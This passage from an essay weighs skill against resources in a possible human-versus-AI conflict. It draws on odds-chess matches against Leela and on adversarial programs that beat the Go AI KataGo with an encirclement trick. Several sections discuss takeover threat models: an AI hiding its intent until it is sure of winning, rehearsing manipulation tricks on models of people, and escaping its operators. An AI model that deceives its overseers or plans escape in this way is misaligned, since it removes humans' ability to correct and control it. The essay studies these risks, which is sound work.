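The experiment shows that the more skilled side can lose if it starts with fewer resources. It doesn't show how big a head start humanity would need. titotal admits this and thinks humanity would need far more than a 30% advantage in numbers, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. One reader pointed out that people regularly beat computer opponents in strategy games, even when the computer gets extra resources. Skill beats resources there too, but designers choose those handicaps so that players can win.

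### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish was also the wrong engine for testing how large a disadvantage skill can overcome, because its search assumes the opponent will always make the best reply. An engine that is a queen down has no good move by that standard, so it needs moves that people tend to answer badly.

Suppose a losing engine can play a quiet move, which leaves it a 5% chance of winning, or set a trap. The trap gives it a 40% chance if the opponent falls for it and a 1% chance if the opponent finds the right reply. An engine that expects the right reply will play the quiet move. But if half of human opponents would fall for the trap, its real value is

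(0.5 × 0.40) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.205

which is four times as good.

To find such traps, an engine needs a model of human error. Volunteers have built one for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the resulting bots on his home computers. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another project member describe the training. A Leela network plays a piece down against a second network trained on human games to imitate people. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns strong play for one side and human play for the other. Each network has needed 100,000 to 500,000 of these games.

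The project started with ordinary Leela networks, adjusted to expect a weaker opponent. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), these networks played badly with several pieces missing and often moved as if a missing bishop were still there.

Extra computing could even make the bots worse. As an ordinary search examines more positions, it finds the right reply to each of its own traps and stops setting them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by limiting how much the search improves the opponent's play. After the search has examined an opponent's possible replies *N* times, it fixes the probability of each reply *a* at

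*P*(*a*) = *n*(*a*) / *N*

where *n*(*a*) is how many of those *N* times it tried reply *a*. For example, if it tried a natural-looking blunder in seven of the first ten, it goes on giving that blunder a probability of 70%, however bad the move turns out to be. The search for the engine's own moves continues as before. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, Joshi's method |
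|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With 25 times as much computing, the engine did ten percentage points worse using ordinary search, but 24 points better when its search allowed for a fallible opponent.

These changes undermined at least one confident forecast. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that each pawn's worth of material is worth about 200 rating points. It concluded that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500, and that a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it. Leela Chess Zero's estimate for its own bots is about 70 rating points per pawn. By the end of 2025, a person needed a rating of about 2400, close to the level of an international master (the title below grandmaster), to break even with Leela at queen odds in fast games.

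The forecast may have been right about AlphaZero, which nobody had trained to play without a queen. It may still hold in slower games, since Kaufman, at 78, generally beats the queen-odds bot when he has more time. But anyone who used the forecast in 2023 to decide how large a head start was safe would have been badly wrong about fast games two years later.

### Matches with masters and grandmasters

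Before Leela, the best engine at knight odds was Komodo Dragon. It won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three matches against grandmasters, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). In an unofficial match under the same time limit, the first specially trained Leela network won fourteen games, drew two and lost two against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

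The table lists the main results since then. The second number in each time limit is the extra time a player gets per move.

| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8½–½ |
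| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Benjamin's match was the first at knight odds with a slow time limit. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced eight games, in which Leela would move almost instantly while the grandmaster had an hour. Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew the other five. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman as saying that after the first day the project let Leela search 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000. Leela scored better than Benjamin from then on, though Kaufman said this could be a coincidence. The next day Caruana, then second in the world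 rankings, scored half a point in nine fast games.

Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, did better against Leela at knight odds than most of his peers. Players from the world's top fifty had scored only 4% in eighty games against the same version, without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura won his first game and meant to stop after three, but he kept playing in the hope of a second win and never got one. He still thought he would win easily at rook odds, but he then lost that match with two wins, five draws and seven losses (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

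The Jerusalem event is the best evidence, because the human players had plenty of time and could win prize money for wins and draws. The event took place on 29 November 2025. The players were rated between 1900 and 2463 and started each game with ninety minutes, while Leela moved at blitz speed and ran up to twelve games at once on a single graphics chip. Leela won 18 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* calculates that this equals the performance of a player rated 2321 with a full set of pieces. The true figure may be higher, because twelve of the seventeen players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

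The players who beat Leela simplified into winning endgames, and they had to play almost perfectly. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with over 90%. Most of Leela's wins came from complicated positions in which the human eventually overlooked something, and few came from obvious blunders.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela across thirty games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes each and one extra second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, finished ahead of Leela, after losing on his first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25 points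 to Leela's 32. Kaufman opened a second challenge on 21 March, with Leela starting without both knights, and expected that winning would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

### Time and trades

More thinking time helps only the human in these games. The project limits how many positions Leela searches, so it moves within a second or two whatever the time limit, while people use the extra minutes to notice traps. At rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in fast games against grandmasters from the top fifty and 2321 in slow games against the Jerusalem players, a difference of almost 600 points.

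Even one extra second per move makes a difference, because beating Leela in the queen-for-knight challenge took more than seventy moves on average. The extra seconds therefore added over a minute to the original three minutes. In one-minute games with no extra seconds, Leela played without its queen and won 338 games and lost 58 against players with Lichess ratings above 3000 at that speed.

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that such fast games prove nothing, because anyone can make "dumb errors of blindness" in them. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, answered that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He agreed that Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. Whittington's objection is a good reason not to rely on Nakamura's or Caruana's results,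 but it hardly applies to the Jerusalem games, which were slower. For games that slow, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. Most people who play chess would therefore lose to Leela at either handicap, even with hours to think.

Trading pieces hurts Leela for the same reason it hurt Stockfish. Kaufman says it is better to be behind nine to eight than five to four, whoever the opponent is. Leela therefore avoids equal trades, sometimes worsening its position to do so. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to a worse square instead of trading it. An equally strong opponent would probably punish the retreat, but people often don't.

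Playing for human mistakes has its own risk. The article compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where someone who always plays paper against an opponent who favors rock will lose once the opponent switches to scissors. Leela also lets opponents repeat moves for a draw when it is far behind. Pablo Restrepo, a member of the TalkChess forum, used this at rook odds by blocking the position and moving his king back and forth. He scored only 2½ points in fourteen fast games, all from draws. Draws count as successes if the weaker side only has to avoid defeat, and the players in Jerusalem avoided defeat in 13 of their 31 games.

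### How much a head start is worth

The same extra piece is worth more to a better player. In a passage titotal quotes, Kaufman, then rated about 2400, said he could give a knight to a student rated 1800 and expect an even match, which makes the knight worth 600 rating points. He thought an 1800 player could give one to a 1400 player, and a 1400 player to an 1100 player. Between average eight-year-olds, a knight is worth perhaps 50 points, because both players will soon lose pieces by accident. This explains why titotal, as a child, lost many games to a father who was a strong player and gave queen odds, but as an adult beats Stockfish at the same odds.

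The online results probably make Leela look better than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which charts games at fourteen handicaps, suggests two reasons. People who keep winning stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing try again. Many also copy Leela's speed and play faster than they should. The comments suggest that people also resign early, because the games are unrated and they can start another at once. The post guesses that all this inflates Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

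Online comparisons between time limits have a similar problem. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler gives results from early 2024 in which Leela, playing without a knight, scored 92% in blitz and 93% in the slower games called rapid. The scores are more likely to be close because different people played at the two speeds than because extra time doesn't help people.

People also improve with practice. One commenter with a blitz rating of about 2470 lost the first few games against Leela at queen odds but was winning more than half after about seventy. Leela's networks learned from people in general, so they don't adapt to a particular opponent the way a person can.

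Leela can still lose when its handicap is very large. A commenter who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess beat it after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights, leaving it a king, a queen, two rooks and its pawns. After some trades, the beginner could check every threat before moving. A more skilful engine might have held out longer, but it would still have needed pieces to make threats.

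### From the board to a real conflict

Odds chess therefore shows that skill and material can each make up for a lack of the other, but not how much of either would be needed outside chess. Nobody knows what would count as a queen in a conflict with an AI, or which side would have it. titotal gives it to humanity, but one reader replied that an AI trained on most of the world's written information would have a large resource of its own. People may also give an AI some of their resources before any conflict starts. Humanity's advantage is probably greatest early on, which is when titotal assumes people discover the danger.

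Resources can also change sides. A captured chess piece leaves the board, but in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, the player who captured it can use it. If the side with 39 points loses a rook to the side with 34, the score becomes 34 to 34 in chess, but 34 to 39 under the shogi rule. Money, computers and allies behave more like shogi pieces, and Cortés's small force grew by gaining local allies. titotal lists defections and betrayal among the real-world features that favour the more intelligent side. Defections can also help the less intelligent side, for example if some AI systems help people against other AI systems.

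titotal's method of winning has no obvious counterpart outside chess. An even trade would have to be a loss that costs both sides about the same but leaves the AI with proportionally less. Switching off data centres might be one, since people depend on them for many things but an AI can't run without computers. It would work only if people were willing to pay that price, and if the AI had no computers elsewhere.

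The organisers in Jerusalem also gave the players ninety minutes. In a real conflict, a fast AI might act before people could meet to discuss it, and many of humanity's resources would be like the rook in the corner, valuable but too slow to use. But people could take precautions years in advance if they recognised the danger.

Another of titotal's readers thought the comparison fails because a chess player knows when the game has begun, while a superintelligence would hide until it was sure of winning, and detecting deceit is itself "a battle of brains". This is a serious objection to relying on early discovery. But it assumes that the AI is already good at hiding when it first has a reason to, and people control its training and can inspect its work before then.

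*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* connects this with AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be trying to escape. It quotes researchers in that field who say such a system would be at a disadvantage because it would know less than its developers about the safeguards, could hardly practise against them, and might get no second chance if caught. The author still doubts that control will work, mostly because people would struggle to tell good safety research from research that only looks good, a problem that odds chess provides no evidence about.

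The lack of practice matters because Leela became so strong at playing with missing pieces through practice. An AI trained on human writing would have something like the networks that imitate human players, but nothing like the hundreds of thousands of training games Leela played against them. People would lack practice too. They would have more resources than the AI, but as little experience using them in such a conflict as a beginner has using an extra knight.

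## Whether superhuman players have weaknesses that people can exploit

Practice may let a weaker player win without any extra resources. In Go, researchers found a weakness in a program far stronger than any human and used it to win almost every game. Such a win seems hopeless if we consider only chess, because Stockfish appears to have no weakness that a person could exploit.

### The encirclement trick

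Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board and try to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself tens of millions of times. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, and KataGo needs little more than a hundred visits per move to be superhuman.

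Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it began by playing at random, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

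The first trick it found was to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little. The researchers blocked it by restricting when KataGo could pass, then repeated the training, and the program found a much better trick:

1. The attacker places a small group where KataGo is likely to surround it.
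2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring.

KataGo often has several chances to save the ring, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, which would take a good home computer more than an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and let it search each one for a billion visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

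The attacking program is otherwise bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked as a novice, and a team member who was new to Go beat it. So a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle, because under Elo the higher-rated player is always the favourite.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would beat almost any opponent, human or machine.

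The likely cause is a shortcut in how KataGo evaluates whether a group is safe. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network adds up liberties by passing information between neighbouring stones. This would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would rarely correct it. In a ring-shaped group, however, the information could travel round the ring, and the network could count the same liberties twice. Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening.

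### Attempts to repair KataGo

Beginning in December 2022, Wu had KataGo play a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the trick was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against a repaired version of KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so the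 transformer might have been better at recognising a large ring.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Prepared positions (December 2023) | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions (December 2023) | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More prepared positions (May 2024) | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
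| Nine rounds of training | newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with that rule, and the gift would have gained it nothing even if the recapture had been legal.

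The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, and the newly trained attacker rarely won when KataGo searched more. But each defence failed against at least one new attack, and most of those attacks were variations on the ring. Humans see these variations as similar and find them about equally easy to defend against.

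Since the vision transformer also lost to the ring attack, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which never exploits it.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a network that mixes both types of layer. The network cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% in a test based on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games. But those were recorded games against KataGo, and the earlier defences had also done well against old attacks. Training a new attacker against this network would be a harder test.

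In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known flaws of self-trained programs. KataGo's volunteers released stronger networks in March and April 2026. The published attacks targeted older networks, so they don't show how often the current program would lose.

### Beating KataGo by playing well

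In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the result a surprising and encouraging sign of human capabilities. But Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

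After losing the first game heavily, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He won the second game by 4½ points and the third by 11½ (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

Shin won by protecting a head start, so his win is similar to the results from odds chess. He was the best player in the world and needed two extra stones to win by playing well. Pelrine, an amateur who knew the trick, could win even after giving KataGo nine extra stones, though he played an older version under different conditions.

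羊城晚报 also notes that when an AI leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents assume that it has an answer, so they avoid fighting. Yudkowsky and Soares advise making much the same assumption about Carlsen's strange moves. This is usually good advice, but anyone who followed it against KataGo would never have tried to capture the ring of stones.

### Fortresses in chess

Chess engines have blind spots too. In a *fortress*, one side has far fewer pieces but the other side cannot break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces, but Black only needs to move the king back and forth to draw. Either player can claim a draw after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move. A beginner can see that the game will be a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the fifty-move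 limit.

A chess engine's evaluation can be very wrong. In a position from the Lichess forum post *This Position BREAKS Stockfish*, the engine put Black ahead by 15.8 pawns, more than the value of a queen and a rook. The position was a forced draw, and no number of extra rooks for Black would have changed that.

A chess engine can evaluate a position wrongly and still play the right moves. The physicist Roger Penrose composed a locked position in which Black has a huge advantage in pieces but White can hold the draw. Engines evaluate the position as lost for White, but Datta writes in *CHESS#1244* that an engine playing White will find the right moves and draw.

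The blind spot matters more when the engine has the stronger side. In a game against Leela in April 2025, Stockfish evaluated its position as practically a certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress that Stockfish's queen and rooks could not enter. The Spectator notes that humans can readily see that the fortress holds, but also that Stockfish went on to win the match.

Stockfish's developers could probably fix much of Stockfish's trouble with fortresses. They accept a change only if it passes a test in which versions of the program play each other, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them has not been worth the added complexity. One commenter on the essay about Stockfish thought it would be easy to make a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall.

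### Finding a weakness and using it

A program can have an excellent record and still lose often to an opponent who can exploit a weakness. Suppose it loses whenever a certain pattern appears and wins every other game, and the pattern comes up by chance in one game in 10,000. It will win about 9,999 of every 10,000 games, but an opponent who can create the pattern in half their games will win half of them.

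The ring is much more useful to a weaker player than a fortress. The attacker can create a ring in almost any game of Go, and capturing it wins the game. Someone playing Stockfish will usually lose long before reaching a fortress, and a fortress only secures a draw.

The Go results therefore support the hope that an AI could outperform people on average and still have a weakness that people could exploit. They are also evidence against assuming that a far more skilled player is *efficient* in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, meaning that it makes no mistakes weaker players can predict. Someone who knows about the ring can predict KataGo's mistake many moves ahead. *Strange intelligence*, an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, describes such a player well.

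*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* draws the opposite lesson, that an AI could have lasting weaknesses and still win a fight for control of the future, just as Stockfish still wins at chess. This holds for weaknesses that people don't know about or can't reach. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it to study Go, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their program did.

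Finding the ring trick took about a million games and 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker could lose as many games as necessary while its opponent stayed the same. When the trick fails, the attacker typically loses almost the whole board. In a real conflict, people might get only one attempt, and failure could have serious consequences.

People might search for an AI's weaknesses beforehand, on a different system. Pelrine also beat another program, Leela Zero, with the same trick, and other players used it against the Chinese program FineArt, whose code is secret. These programs probably shared the weakness because they had learned in similar ways. Practising on an AI's predecessors would be less reliable. When Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against an early version of KataGo, the attacker did badly against later versions.

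### An opponent that changes

Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo would stay the same while they looked for a weakness. An AI that could update itself after a defeat might lose to each trick only once. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest using this difference to defend the program, by updating it while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

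But such an AI would have to recognise its mistake and survive the first defeat. KataGo's estimates gave almost no warning, and Wu, rather than KataGo, arranged the new training after learning of the attack. Fixing the weakness to one version of the ring also left KataGo open to others, so an AI might have to repair itself many times. If people kept several tricks in reserve, they might use them together before it could respond.

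More search during the game helps the AI defend itself, but a good attacker can partly offset this. Pelrine examined ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake against an early version of the attacker. With about 300 times as much search, KataGo found a winning move in most of them. An attacker trained against deeper search then set longer traps, with an average of 8.4 moves between the mistake and the capture instead of 6.4.

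The same method could work against people if an AI had a good model of human behaviour to practise on, as Leela did. It could then test tricks in private and use only the ones that worked. People may also share weaknesses, as the Go programs did, so a trick that worked on one person might work on many.

A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, but KataGo still lost to new versions of it after training on many examples. People could warn each other about an AI's tricks in the same way, if someone noticed them in time.

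## How far extra intelligence helps outside a game

Chess programs passed the best humans long ago, and each new version of Stockfish still plays better than the last. Extra thought keeps helping in chess because the board shows everything a player needs to find the best move, and nothing outside the game interferes. Elsewhere, people often fail because they lack facts, and thinking harder doesn't always supply them. A superintelligence would have its biggest advantage where people already have the facts but draw too few conclusions from them.

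### What three frames of video can show

Yudkowsky thinks people infer far too little from nearly everything they see. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star a second, and people read the changes as a binary code. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture. The next picture arrives ten years later.

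Some physicists suspect that the first picture shows objects in five-dimensional space. The second picture supports this and shows how the objects move, and the third shows how they accelerate. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. Much later, people realise that the senders are rather dim aliens running our universe as a simulation. Humans learn the aliens' psychology, get access to their internet and trick one of them into mixing some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture builds tiny machines that the humans control. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, so the humans live about sixty billion times as fast.

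In the story, the humans stand for an AI and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that even Einstein fell far short of using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though perhaps not as the most likely one.

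Yudkowsky accepts that anyone can learn only so much from a given amount of data. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one of about a million equally likely theories. A webcam picture contains millions of bits, but a bit helps only if it is correlated with the answer.

titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish at odds and a computational physicist by training, replied that the video contains almost nothing about gravity. Two frames might reveal that the apple is a solid object, because the marks near its centre shift more than those near its edge as it turns. A few more would show that it falls with constant acceleration. After that, each new frame mostly repeats the earlier ones.

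According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples is too weak for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, their attraction would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

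Many other theories fit the video just as well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull everything down with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object roughly 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. Henry Cavendish used lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. Relativity is even harder to detect. Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers needed telescopes and long records to notice.

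titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. Neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's was in the code that produced them, so no intelligence could have found the real law in those pictures.

titotal is arguing against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. A mind that listed every fairly simple theory would have relativity somewhere on its list. But the list would be of little use until something ruled out the rivals, and for that the mind would need better observations. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story need them. They read the aliens' physics papers and learn from the aliens' experiments before they attempt to escape. A real AI would have papers like these from the start, as titotal acknowledges, so it would not have to rediscover gravity. It would face the same difficulty with facts that nobody has measured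 yet.

### Why better measurement buys so little

Even a thinker who knows all the relevant laws cannot predict some things. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object could calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) replies that nobody can know the positions exactly, and that in a *chaotic* system a small error grows exponentially.

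Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 cm wide. If the ball hits a curved disk slightly to one side of where you expected, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and the difference widens on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least

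2*L*/*R* = (2 × 5)/2 = 5

After *n* bounces, an initial error *e* has grown to at least 5ⁿ × *e*. A forecast is useless once the error reaches 2 cm, because the ball might then miss the disk altogether. The number of bounces you can predict is therefore at most

*n* = log(2 cm / *e*) / log 5

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
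| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| width of an atom (0.0000001 mm) | 11.9 |

Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the measurement makes it possible to predict log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4, more bounces. Going from a millimetre to the width of an atom, a ten-million-fold improvement, adds only ten. Quantum mechanics prevents any further progress, so even a superintelligence could not predict a thirteenth bounce.

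Weather forecasts have a similar problem. Zhang and Emanuel (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, put the useful range of a forecast at about ten days. They estimate that making the errors in the starting data ten times smaller would extend that range by up to five days, and by much less for small events such as thunderstorms. At five days for each tenfold improvement, a thirty-day forecast would need errors 10,000 times smaller. Even that may not be enough, because their simulations suggest that a limit would remain with nearly perfect data and a nearly perfect model.

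A more recent experiment seems to break this limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, ran the AI weather model GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days, and a set adjusted over a longer period kept some skill for more than thirty days. But the adjustments require knowing the later weather, so the method can't yet forecast anything.

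Part of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. In a second AI model, the same starting conditions reduced the error by at most 21%. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, later got a similar improvement by adjusting GraphCast instead of the starting conditions. Selz and Craig, in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that an AI model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, which could make the weather look more predictable than it is.

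### Steering without a forecast

Good pinball players beat bad ones even though nobody can predict thirteen bounces. Heninger explains that professionals keep the ball away from the disks as much as they can, catch it on a flipper, and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that intelligence usually works this way, by making the outcomes one wants more likely rather than by "being a brain in a vat and predicting things".

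Frequent corrections can also replace a long forecast. Suppose a player could nudge the ball back to within 0.1 mm of the intended path after every bounce. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and another nudge would reduce it to 0.1 mm or less. The player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely by predicting only one bounce ahead each time.

Researchers have controlled a simple simulated system in roughly this way. The mathematician Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of moving air has just three variables, and its path traces two loops, switching between them unpredictably. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) showed that small, repeated nudges could keep the path in one loop. The nudges could be smaller when the controller planned further ahead, because the same sensitivity that makes chaotic systems hard to forecast had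 more time to amplify them.

The method has worked less well on anything like real weather. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), researchers tried it on a simulated tropical cyclone. They could not reliably find small nudges that used chaos to change the storm, even though they gave the controller a perfect model of it. In *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, Dubé and Després say the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to nudge every unstable motion into a stable one, and they call this hope a mistake.

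Steering also requires continued contact, because the error grows as before once the player stops nudging the pinball. In a conflict, the other side is steering too. Another reader of the essay pointed out that opponents who react quickly could undo an AI's small interventions even if they were far less intelligent.

Averages are often easier to predict than single events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July next year, but past records give a good estimate of how many days that month will be wet. Heninger and Johnson accept this and think a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. They add that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably.

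Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that errors in predicting networks of neurons typically grow large in less than a second. If so, an AI could not plan a conversation by running an exact copy of someone's brain to see how they would answer. But people often manipulate each other without copying anyone's brain, and an AI could watch a person's reactions and adjust, as a salesman does. Chaos is a better objection to the idea that an AI could say one odd sentence to its operator and set off a long chain of events that ends in its escape.

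*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if unpredictable systems prevented an AI from planning successfully, they would prevent people from doing so too. The argument from chaos therefore also needs the claim that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which nobody has shown. AI Impacts itself concludes that chaos makes the likely gap in skill between people and a superintelligence smaller, but not close to zero. It therefore thinks Barak and Edelman are probably wrong that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

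### The air conditioner

If the world still contains useful regularities that people don't know, an AI that found them could do things nobody would predict. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates this with someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the facts it relies on.

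An air conditioner moves heat using a fluid that boils easily. At low pressure the fluid evaporates inside the house and absorbs heat. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter than the air outside, so it gives off heat there and turns back into a liquid. A valve lowers the pressure again and the cycle repeats. People in the eleventh century could have noticed that evaporating water cools the skin. They had no way of knowing that pressure changes the temperature at which a liquid boils, so they would have seen no reason for the compressor or the valve.

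Arbital calls an agent *strongly cognitively uncontainable* if it knows facts that we don't and can use them in strategies that we wouldn't recognise as successful, even if we saw them in advance. This goes further than Vingean uncertainty about a chess engine's moves, because the engine's human opponent knows what every piece can do.

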